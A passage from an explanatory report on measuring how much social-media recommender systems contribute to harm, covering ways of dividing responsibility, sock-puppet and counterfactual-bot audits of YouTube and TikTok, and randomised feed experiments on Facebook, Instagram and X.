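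That resembles an equal split only by coincidence, because the degrees measure how close each cause was to making the difference and need not add up to 100%. For a user who needed both the posts and the ranking, each cause is decisive and has a degree of 1, which makes 2 in total. The average degree over the excess injuries in the original table is between 75% and 80% for ranking and between 90% and 95% for the posts.

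Chockler and Halpern's measure may be a better guide to how people judge responsibility than to how courts should divide money. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people played a triangle-counting game in a group. A model based on this measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within the group more accurately than a simple counterfactual model.

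Shapley's rule does divide the harm in the case of the two services. Whichever service comes first adds 200 injuries and the other adds none, so each averages 100. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, use the rule to assess each wrongdoer's contribution in such cases.

### Can any fact settle the split?

An exact split of the interaction has to come from a rule that somebody chose, even if an investigator could learn what would have happened to every user in all four versions of the service. For a user harmed only by the two causes together, she would learn that removing either the posts or the ranking would have kept the user well. Those facts don't establish that ranking was half of the cause, or any other fraction. Similarly, if a safe opens only when two people turn their keys, studying the lock further won't show that one key did 60%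 of the opening.

The choice matters a great deal here because the interaction is so large.

| How to divide the 130 | Ranking | Posts | Ranking's share of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the posts | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| In proportion to what each does alone | 57 | 143 | 29% |
| Equally (Shapley) | 85 | 115 | 42.5% |
| By fault, with 75% to the platform | 117.5 | 82.5 | 59% |
| All to ranking | 150 | 50 | 75% |

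Biologists have had a similar argument about genes and environment. Northcott writes in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* that, by wide agreement, it makes no sense to credit either one in particular for a trait in a single case, because their effects are entangled. Across a population, he adds, one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation. That measure can mislead when applied to platforms, because a cause that everyone shares explains no variation. If all users have the ranked feed and half of them see fasting posts, the differences in injuries between users will depend on the posts and not at all on ranking, even if a chronological feed would have prevented many of those injuries.

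Defenders of the Shapley value can accept that the causal facts allow a range of divisions. Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if each party pays for at least the harm it would have caused alone and at most the harm it added to the rest. Ranking's share could then be anything from 20 to 150 injuries. Their case for one point in the range rests on the economist Peyton Young's proof that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the payments add up to the total harm, parties that add the same harm to every combination pay the same, and a party's payment doesn't fall unless the harm it adds to some combination falls.

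The proportional split in the table violates the last of these conditions. Suppose the posts become more dangerous, so that they harm 180 users without ranking instead of 150, and 330 with it instead of 300. Ranking still adds 20 injuries without the posts and 150 with them. But its share under the proportional rule falls from 57 injuries to 46, while its Shapley share stays at 85. People have a reason to reject the proportional rule if they think a platform's share shouldn't shrink because someone else's conduct got worse.

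Equal treatment is harder to defend. Ferey and Dehez quote Young's own warning that it isn't plausible when the parties differ in some other way that ought to affect the division. A company that tuned its feed for engagement and a woman who described her own fast probably differ in this way. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that Shapley values are better than simple counterfactual credit, which gives odd results when several people contribute. But five months later, in *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) outlined an impossibility theorem for attribution, which he compared to Arrow's proof that no method of combining ranked votes can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Shapley's rule seems best treated as a fair default for people who have no agreed reason to favour either side.

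Fault can be such a reason. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of US law, recommends two steps in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. The jury first separates the parts of the damage it can assign by causation, then divides each remaining part by percentages of responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that this procedure is equivalent to a Shapley value with unequal weights.

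They illustrate it with an English case from 2001, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. A woman with a leg weakened by polio fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank was wholly responsible for the fall. It was also a cause of the amputation, since without the fall she wouldn't have been in the hospital's care. But the court thought the doctors were much more to blame for the amputation, so it assigned 25% of that harm to the bank and 75% to the hospital trust. The bank's total share was therefore £81,947 and the trust's was £84,006.

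Dividing by fault suits the way courts work, but it makes the result depend on a judgement that data can't supply. Luo and colleagues applied four rules to one set of lung cancer data, and the share for smoking ranged from about 33% to 62%. They leave the choice of rule to people who know the field. In a platform case, one side of the division may also consist of thousands of people who did nothing wrong. If the people who wrote the fasting posts bear no fault, the platform takes the whole interaction and ranking's total rises to 150. Perhaps nobody should then pay for the 50 injuries that the posts cause alone.

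For some decisions, a division that adds up to 100% is the wrong thing to calculate. A regulator who wants to know what a chronological feed would achieve needs the figure of 150, because the Shapley figure of 85 doesn't describe the effect of any intervention on ranking. Ferey and Dehez note that giving wrongdoers the right incentives can require them to pay more in total than the victim lost, because each should pay for the full harm that its own conduct adds.

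How much the split matters to the injured user depends on the form of liability. Under joint and several liability, she can recover all her damages from any one wrongdoer, who may then claim contributions from the others, so the percentages affect only what the wrongdoers owe each other. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes her only its own share. If the platform's share is 42.5% and the people who wrote the posts are anonymous or have no money, she will not recover the other 57.5%.

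## Simulating what a user would have seen without recommendations

Every method of dividing responsibility for a harm needs estimates of what would have happened on versions of the service that never ran. Researchers outside a platform can't switch off its recommender to see what people would watch without it. But they can create artificial users, control everything those users do, and record what the platform offers them.

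### Auditing with automated accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, a researcher tests a recommender using automated accounts that pose as people. She first chooses a persona, such as a teenager curious about dieting, and trains an account by having it search for or watch videos that suit the persona. She then gives the account a rule for choosing what to watch next and records everything the platform recommends. Finally, she labels the recommended videos and compares them with those recommended to an account with a different history or rule.

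Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained more than 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one of five political groups ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded its homepage and had it follow YouTube's "up next" suggestions through 20 videos. To label a video, they found Twitter users who had posted about it and counted the well-known left-wing figures ($L$) and right-wing figures ($R$) whom those users followed. The video's slant is

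$$\frac{R-L}{R+L}$$

which runs from −1 to +1. With 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, a video scores +0.5.

The results depend on which part of the service the researcher examines. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) collected YouTube's recommendations from the homepage, search results, autoplay and the sidebar, using machines in Kyrgyzstan, and used each sock puppet only once so that no history carried over. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) audited YouTube's news section during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each bot picked a video at random, watched it for about five minutes and let autoplay choose the next four. At every step, the bot also recorded 20 recommendations that it didn't watch, which showed much more of what YouTube was offering than the autoplay choices alone.

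If the platform doesn't detect a persona's traits, the audit will find no personalisation, even if the platform personalises what real people see. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) therefore first checked each account's main feed for signs that TikTok had detected the account's political leaning.

Chance is another problem, because two accounts that behave identically still get somewhat different feeds. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) measured this noise by running a pair of identical bots through four sessions of 250 videos each. If, for example, two identical accounts had 60 of every 100 videos in common, an overlap of 58 with an account that has a different history would be no evidence of personalisation.

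### Why audits and browsing records seemed to disagree

For several years, audits and records of real people's viewing supported opposite conclusions. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, included seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the 100,000-puppet audit, also concluded that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content".

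The findings in the published version were milder. Over the 20 videos, the average slant of the like-minded videos that very-right puppets watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, but the share of recommendations from channels listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth.

Data from browsing panels, whose members let a company record the web pages they visit, suggested that recommendations mattered less. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) studied 309,813 Americans between 2016 and 2019. People reached 36% of far-right videos from another YouTube video and 8% from YouTube's homepage, the main places where recommendations appear. They reached 41% from other websites. Far-right videos were no more common late in a viewing session than early in it, even though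 recommendations would have had more chances to steer people towards them by then.

A panel records only what people clicked, so it can't show which recommendations they ignored. The last click before a video is also a poor guide to why someone watched it. If a user discovers a fasting channel through a YouTube recommendation in January and returns through a forum link in March, the March visit counts as coming from outside YouTube. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* similarly notes that panel studies don't rule out that recommendations first introduced viewers to extreme material.

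Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, asked why an algorithm that favours extreme content doesn't drive people to consume it. They simulated 600 users and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right. The extreme topics appealed strongly to only a few users. At each step, the recommender offered a user 20 videos that similar users had watched.

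When users picked from the recommendations at random, extreme videos gradually took up a larger share of them. For a user who started with one far-right video, the far-right share rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users tended to pick what they liked, they watched fewer extreme videos on average than if they had chosen freely from the whole catalogue. So an audit that follows recommendations at random and a panel study of people who pick what they like could get different results for the same recommender, and both could be accurate.

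The simulation offers a possible explanation, and its designers compare it to an existence proof. They tried one set of parameters. They also gave each user fixed tastes, so the simulation leaves out any tastes that recommendations create.

### Counterfactual bots

The disagreement persisted because neither method compared a real person with a copy of that person who behaved differently. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They started with a panel of 87,988 Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They drew 24,871 sequences of 120 videos from the 4,583 panelists who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. Only about 1% of these sequences consisted largely of far-right news, so the researchers oversampled them. The main experiment used 93 far-right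 sequences and 32 centrist ones.

In the learning phase, four bots, each logged in to YouTube, watch the first 60 videos in one person's history. They watch each video for half as long as the person did, up to ten minutes. YouTube then has the same information about all four bots.

In the observation phase, the control bot watches the next 60 videos that the real person watched. The other three bots choose only from YouTube's recommendations. One always plays the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the first 30 videos there, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers ran each experiment between two and three times on average, to allow for chance.

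They gave every video the partisanship score of its channel, where 0 is average and positive scores lean right. They then calculated

$$\hat{y}_{\text{pref}} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{algorithm}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the scores of what the control bot and a recommendation-following bot watched. A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied, and the researchers interpret the gap as the person's preference.

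The gap was positive for all three rules. In a regression that allowed for what the bots had watched in the learning phase, it started at 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for the random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. Each far-right video in the learning phase widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so it was widest for the people who watched the most far-right material. The gap didn't change over the 60 videos. An additional experiment with viewers of far-left videos had similar results.

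These results count strongly against the claim that YouTube in early 2023 pushed typical partisan viewers further than they would go on their own. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened without recommendations, because the control bot repeats choices a real person made while YouTube was recommending videos to her, and the other bots remove her choices but keep the recommendations.

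| | With recommendations | Without recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| The person chooses | Control bot | Not observed |
| A fixed rule chooses | Recommendation-following bots | Nothing to follow |

Suppose a user watched 30 fasting videos in the second half of her history, and a bot that followed recommendations watched 12. If YouTube had recommended nothing, she might have searched for fasting videos and still watched 30, or she might have lost interest after 5. The recommender's excess share of her viewing is zero in the first case and 25 out of 30, or 83%, in the second, but the gap between her and the bot is 18 in both. A company can therefore cite such a result to show that its recommender was milder than the user's own choices, but not that she would have watched the same videos without it.

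A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations stop reflecting a user's earlier viewing. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. After roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar's recommendations were as moderate as a centrist viewer's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Starting the bots on 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the homepage's change further but didn't affect the sidebar.

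Both experiments compressed months of viewing into two or three days and used only desktop histories. YouTube had also changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so the findings don't apply to the earlier version.

### TikTok and YouTube in 2025 and 2026

On TikTok, the user's own behaviour has a large and rapid effect on what is recommended. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new accounts for the first week of January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, with phrases such as "depression help". An AI model then classified each video in the feed by whether it concerned mental health, and watched or skipped it according to the account's rule.

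| What the account did after searching | Share of its feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watched mental-health videos for 25 extra seconds and skipped the rest | About 45% |
| Watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skipped mental-health videos and watched the rest for longer | 11–13% |

The wording of the search made little difference to these totals but did affect the mix of videos. Among the accounts that kept watching mental-health videos, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those whose searches had expressed distress got more potentially harmful videos. Potentially harmful videos appeared under every combination of search and behaviour, and some concerned suicide or self-harm.

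The difference between 45% and 12% is an interaction, because it requires both a user who lingers and a system that responds to lingering. The audit can't show how much the initial search contributed, since all 30 accounts made one. Measuring that would require a group of accounts that never searched.

Users may find it hard to stop seeing a topic. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, developed a way to clone TikTok accounts by sending the service a copy of another account's viewing history. For each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), they trained an account to show interest and made four clones. Two skipped videos on the topic, and two marked them "Not Interested". After 200 videos, one of each pair began watching the topic again while the other continued as before.

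Both signals reduced unwanted content, and the "Not Interested" button usually worked better, although TikTok hides it in a menu. But when accounts started watching the topic again, the topic often took over their feeds, more so for cooking and fitness than for betting. Since the clones had identical histories, any difference between their feeds beyond noise must come from their behaviour after the split. This method follows the same logic as the counterfactual bots, but it varies what a user does instead of whether she chooses at all.

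*MYTHTRIAGE* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) measured how common eight myths about opioid addiction are on YouTube, including the claim that medication merely replaces one drug with another. The researchers ran 73 searches and found that nearly 20% of the 2,893 results supported a myth. For kratom, a drug that sellers falsely promote as a safe alternative to opioids, 36% of videos supported myths and 22% opposed them. They then followed the top four recommendations from each video, five levels deep. Of the recommendations on myth-supporting videos, 12.7% led to another myth-supporting video at the first level and up to 22% did at deeper levels.

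Jung and colleagues used no personas and took the links from YouTube's programming interfaces, so their figures describe how videos connect to one another and not what any particular patient would see. Calling the 22% figure amplification would also require a baseline, such as the equivalent percentage for videos that oppose the myths.

Audit findings can go out of date within a few years. Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits in January and February 2025. This took about nine person-months because the site had changed so much. In one of the original audits, following an account influenced the feed most, but by 2025 watching a video had the strongest effect.

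### Replaying a platform from a fitted model

Bots show how a platform treats individual accounts, but not what would happen if everybody's feed changed at once. To estimate that, researchers can fit a mathematical model to records of real behaviour, alter the part that represents the recommender, and rerun the model.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, whose model of a chronological feed came up earlier, did this for Italian political debate on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. It predicts how often each user will retweet each politician or news outlet in a given month:

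$$\text{expected retweets} = \nu \times q \times p$$

Here $\nu$ is the number of posts the user sees, $q$ is the share of them from this author, and $p$ is the chance that the user retweets one after seeing it. $\nu$ and $q$ describe exposure, and $p$ describes engagement. If a user sees 200 posts, a tenth of them from one newspaper, and retweets 5% of that newspaper's posts, they will retweet the newspaper once.

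The recommender affects $q$, which depends on how often the author posts and how much attention similar users gave that author in the previous month. To simulate the debate with a chronological feed, the researchers set $q$ by the posting-frequency rule described earlier and left the other terms unchanged. They assumed that each user followed the authors she had retweeted the month before. In the simulation, retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month. Users spread their attention over more authors, and the audiences of different groups of authors overlapped more.

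The researchers first tested the model against a simple baseline, which predicts that everyone will do what they did last month. The model outperformed the baseline in 54 of 55 months, failing only in March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. The researchers then compared simulated months with real ones and found correlations of 0.86 for retweets per user, 0.85 for the diversity of attention and 0.61 for the separation of audiences. However, simulated differences in diversity were only about half as large as real ones.

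They fitted the model's six parameters to the same months they tested it on, which makes any model look more accurate than it is. Overfitting is probably a minor concern, though, because each month contained more than half a million pairs of users and authors. A more serious problem is that the data record only what users retweeted, not what they saw. Retweets depend on both how many posts a user saw and what share of them the user retweeted. A user who saw 100 posts and retweeted 2% of them has two retweets in the data, as does one who saw 20 and retweeted 10%. The model separates exposure from engagement by making assumptions about how each depends on past behaviour, and a good fit to retweets can't confirm those assumptions.

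The replay also keeps authors' posts the same and doesn't let users discover new authors. A platform has viewing records that would remove the need to guess what users saw, and a court could order it to produce them.

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) used simulations to test whether groups of coordinated accounts can get content recommended to other people. Each run was paired with an otherwise identical one in which the accounts did nothing. On a music dataset, coordination raised the target content's share of recommendations by 47 percentage points under popularity ranking, but by almost nothing under random recommendation. This shows that a ranking rule can turn coordinated activity into exposure. However, the 47-point figure isn't a reliable estimate for an actual service, because the simulated users aren't calibrated to real listeners.

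### How simulated users mislead

A bot with an unrealistic persona may get recommendations that no real person gets. Few people, for example, watch 100 videos of one political leaning in a row, as the YouTube puppets did. Auditors can detect this problem by comparing the bot's training history with histories from a panel of real users. It is harder to notice when the platform ignores some of what a bot does. Mosnar and colleagues used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records on their own bots, and found that TikTok may not have counted the bots' likes and follows in some scenarios. An audit that relied on those likes would have wrongly concluded that liking a video has no effect.

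If no person follows the bot's rule for choosing videos, the findings are likely to change when the rule does. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their puppets always accepted the next recommendation, so the audit shows what would happen to someone who did the same. It helps to run several rules. The three rules for counterfactual bots all produced a gap in the same direction, which is reassuring, but the largest gap was nearly three times the smallest. Anyone who quotes only one of these gaps should explain why a real user would follow the rule that produced it.

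An average can hide the effects on the people who matter most in an injury case. Suppose recommendations lead 95 users to watch two fewer fasting videos each and another five to watch 20 more each. The average falls by 0.9 videos per user, so reporting only the average would make the recommender look protective. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) studied a 2020 sample of 1,181 Americans and found that viewing of extremist channels was heavily concentrated in a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment. Non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for those channels. A low average can also hide widespread exposure. In the 100,000-puppet audit, problematic channels never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations on average, yet 36% of the puppets encountered at least one. A study should therefore report the whole distribution,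 and separate results for vulnerable users if it has enough of them. Counterfactual bots make this possible, but the group with the heaviest far-right viewing contained only 17 histories.

Labelling errors matter most when the harmful content is rare. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of fasting videos and wrongly flag 2% of everything else. If fasting videos make up 1% of one feed and 2% of another, the classifier will report 2.8% and 3.6%. Both figures are too high, and the measured amplification ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3. Jamie and colleagues had a person check 100 videos and found that their AI model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 65% for potentially harmful content. They argue that comparisons between their groups should still hold if the error rates are similar in each. Even then, only the direction of a difference is reliable. Its size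 can be wrong, as it is in the example, where the error rates are the same for both feeds.

The last problem is that the recommender may have shaped the viewing history a bot copies, which affects even a perfect copy of a real person. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated this feedback loop and found that each person's consumption narrowed over time, however often people accepted recommendations. Suppose a user had no interest in fasting until YouTube began suggesting videos about it in January. A bot trained on her viewing in June will reproduce that interest, and the formula will count it as her own preference.

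One way to detect this is to train bots on successively earlier parts of the same history. If bots that start from her viewing in December and follow only recommendations watch as many fasting videos as she did, the recommender could have led her to them without any prior interest on her part. If only the bots that start in June watch that many, her own choices between December and June probably mattered. The test works only if the recommender still behaves as it did when she used it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not run their bots on YouTube as it was before 2019. An expert who begins work years after an injury will usually have the same problem unless the company has kept the old system.

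## Changing the feed for randomly chosen users

Bots can record what a platform would show someone, but not whether that content would contribute to an eating disorder or change the person's opinion of a politician. To measure a feed's effects on people, a researcher has to change it for some real users and leave it alone for others.

Users should be assigned to the changed feed at random. In the first section's example, harm was nearly five times as common among users who got recommendations, even though the recommendations had no effect. If those users had been chosen by coin flip instead of by the system, about 20% of each group would already have been interested in extreme fasting, and about 7% of each group would have come to harm. Random assignment also tends to balance unmeasured traits, which adjusting for past behaviour can't do. Some chance differences between the groups will remain,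 but they shrink as the groups grow.

### What the experimenter has to choose

The experimenter must choose a baseline to replace the ranked feed, and decide whom to assign, how long to run the trial, what to measure and whether to involve the platform.

Participants are usually volunteers, who can differ from typical users even when random assignment makes the comparison among them fair. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users to join a set of trials before the 2020 US election, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed. In one of these trials, participants whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user.

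A week may be long enough to change someone's mood, while an eating disorder may take months to develop. Some outcomes are also harder to measure. Researchers can count views and likes from the platform's own records, but they need surveys to measure attitudes and may need medical records to identify illnesses.

If the platform cooperates, researchers can change feeds inside the phone app and record everything that participants see. Otherwise, they can pay people to change a setting or install a browser extension that reorders the feed before it appears. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains the extension method for other researchers. These extensions don't change the feed in the phone app.

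Some participants don't use the feed they were assigned. Researchers normally still compare the groups as assigned, because dropping these participants would reintroduce self-selection. This comparison gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is smaller than the feed's effect on those who use it. Suppose 80% of one group use the new feed, nobody in the other group does, and the first group has 8 fewer injuries per 1,000 people. The effect among those who switched is then 8/0.8, or 10 fewer injuries per 1,000.

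### The 2020 election studies

Meta and a team of outside academics ran the best-known trials on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 presidential election. Three of the trials each changed the feed in a different way for three months.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, so whether the chronological feed was better depends on which change matters more.

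*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a trial that removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less. They also knew less about the news afterwards, although it's uncertain whether this would hold for users in general.

The third trial, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), covered 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, including nonpolitical posts. On a typical day, 143 of the 267 posts that participants saw in the usual feed came from like-minded sources, compared with 92 of 255 in the altered feed.

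| Facebook feed | From like-minded sources | From sources on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| Usual ranking without reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

None of the three trials found a significant change in affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. Nyhan and colleagues also measured seven other attitudes, such as ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of their eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and they could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. An effect of 0.12 would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

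The project was still producing similar results in 2026. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarisation among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

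### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

A randomised trial compares the changed feed with whatever feed the other group had at the time, and in November 2020 that feed was unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that during the trials Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The paper on the chronological feed hadn't mentioned these changes.

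That paper reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Some readers took this to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used separate Meta data on news links and found that the untrustworthy share of news views dropped by about 24% for a period that began on election day, 3 November, and ended the following March. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

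Their figures allow a rough correction. If untrustworthy content had a share of 100 in the chronological feed, it had 59.1 in the ranked feed, a gap of 41%. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the trial, the figure without them would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, and the gap 22%. But the trial ran from 24 September to 23 December, and only 51 of its 91 days fell on or after election day. Applying the 24% reduction to those days alone gives a figure of about 68 without the changes and a gap of 32%. On either calculation, the ranked feed still shows less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but the gap is smaller than 41%.

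This correction is only approximate. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and didn't cover exactly the same period, and that a surge of election misinformation could have affected their estimate. The emergency changes may also have altered what users with chronological feeds saw, by reducing what their friends came across and shared.

Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Princeton's school of public affairs quoted Guess as saying only that the team had found limited evidence of effects on attitudes and behaviour off the platform (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Bagchi and colleagues consider the general caveat about ranking inadequate because the control condition changed partway through the trial. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* continues the argument,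 objecting that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Anyone who relies on the chronological-feed paper should also consult the correction that *Science* published in December 2024.

Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, so the emergency measures don't invalidate the trial. But they meant that the trial compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that was partly under emergency settings. If ordinary ranking does more harm than emergency ranking, it could still affect attitudes even though the trial found no effect on them.

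Critics also question Meta's role. Nyhan and colleagues report that the academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, and that Meta could not block publication. But Meta controlled the system they were studying. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) notes in a UTS commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), that the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission".

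### Reordering posts in the browser

Researchers can avoid that dependence by altering the feed after the platform has sent it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this with American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed, and an AI model checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of the average feed.

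The trial lasted ten days, with no changes for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of the treated group. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day. These came from other participants' feeds because the researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts.

Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

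| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the trial | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth with about three years of the recent rise in hostility between American partisans. The confidence intervals barely exclude zero, though, and the effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. Likes, reposts and time spent on X didn't change significantly.

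This effect is smaller than the one in an earlier test on a fixed feed. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), participants read a prepared feed for about five minutes. Moving antidemocratic posts down lowered their average score for partisan animosity from 74.8 to 69.3. People in the X trial read their own feeds during an election campaign, amid the rest of their daily lives.

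The X trial shows how hostile posts affect readers and what the platform could achieve by moving them. It doesn't measure how much hostility X's ranking adds, because nobody in it had a chronological feed. Combining the trial with a measurement of amplification gives a rough estimate of ranking's effect on warmth. Moving hostile posts down removed about 9.7 in every 100 posts and raised warmth by 2.11 degrees. Milli and colleagues found that ranking added 3.1 hostile posts per 100, so if the effect is proportional, ranking would lower warmth by about 0.7 degrees. The two studies defined hostility differently and took place more than a year apart, so this figure is only a guide to scale.

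### Turning the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds and found a difference that the Meta trials could not have detected. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Because 24% had previously used the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for those users as well as turning it off for the rest.

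| Outcome, in standard deviations | Turning it on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
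| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% thought every aspect of the Trump investigations was unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect on attitudes.

The difference between the two effects is real. Significance alone would not show this, because one estimate can be significant and another not even when the two barely differ. If the effects were equal and opposite, turning the algorithm off would have changed the overall index by −0.12. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which comfortably excludes −0.12. The group that turned the algorithm off was also three times as large, so its estimate is more precise.

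The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People who turned the algorithm off kept the accounts they already followed, so posts from those accounts kept appearing in their feeds.

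People who choose a chronological feed may react differently from people who accept the default. In this experiment, those who had chosen it were older, better educated and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and the asymmetry remained, but they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

In the trial of hostile posts, adding such posts changed warmth by about as much as removing them, even though adding them changed exposure far less. Per percentage point of the feed, adding them had four to five times the effect of removing them. But the intervals are wide, and the added posts matched the reader's own politics, so they may have been more persuasive.

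The difference between turning the algorithm off and turning it on matters in an injury case. Suppose ranking introduces a user to ten fasting accounts in January and she follows them all. A trial that moves her to a chronological feed in June may find no effect, because the same accounts fill the new feed. Yet without ranking she might never have found any of them. A trial that turns the algorithm off estimates what a remedy would achieve now. But a claim for past injury depends on what would have happened if she had never had the ranked feed, and a trial that turns the algorithm on for people who haven't used it comes closer to estimating that.

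The second kind of trial is hard to run ethically for serious harms. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, to limit the risk to participants, and noted that an increase might have had a larger effect. An ethics board is unlikely to let a researcher show extra fasting posts to randomly chosen teenagers. The trials that are easiest to approve may therefore understate the algorithm's effect.

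### Why exposure changed more than attitudes

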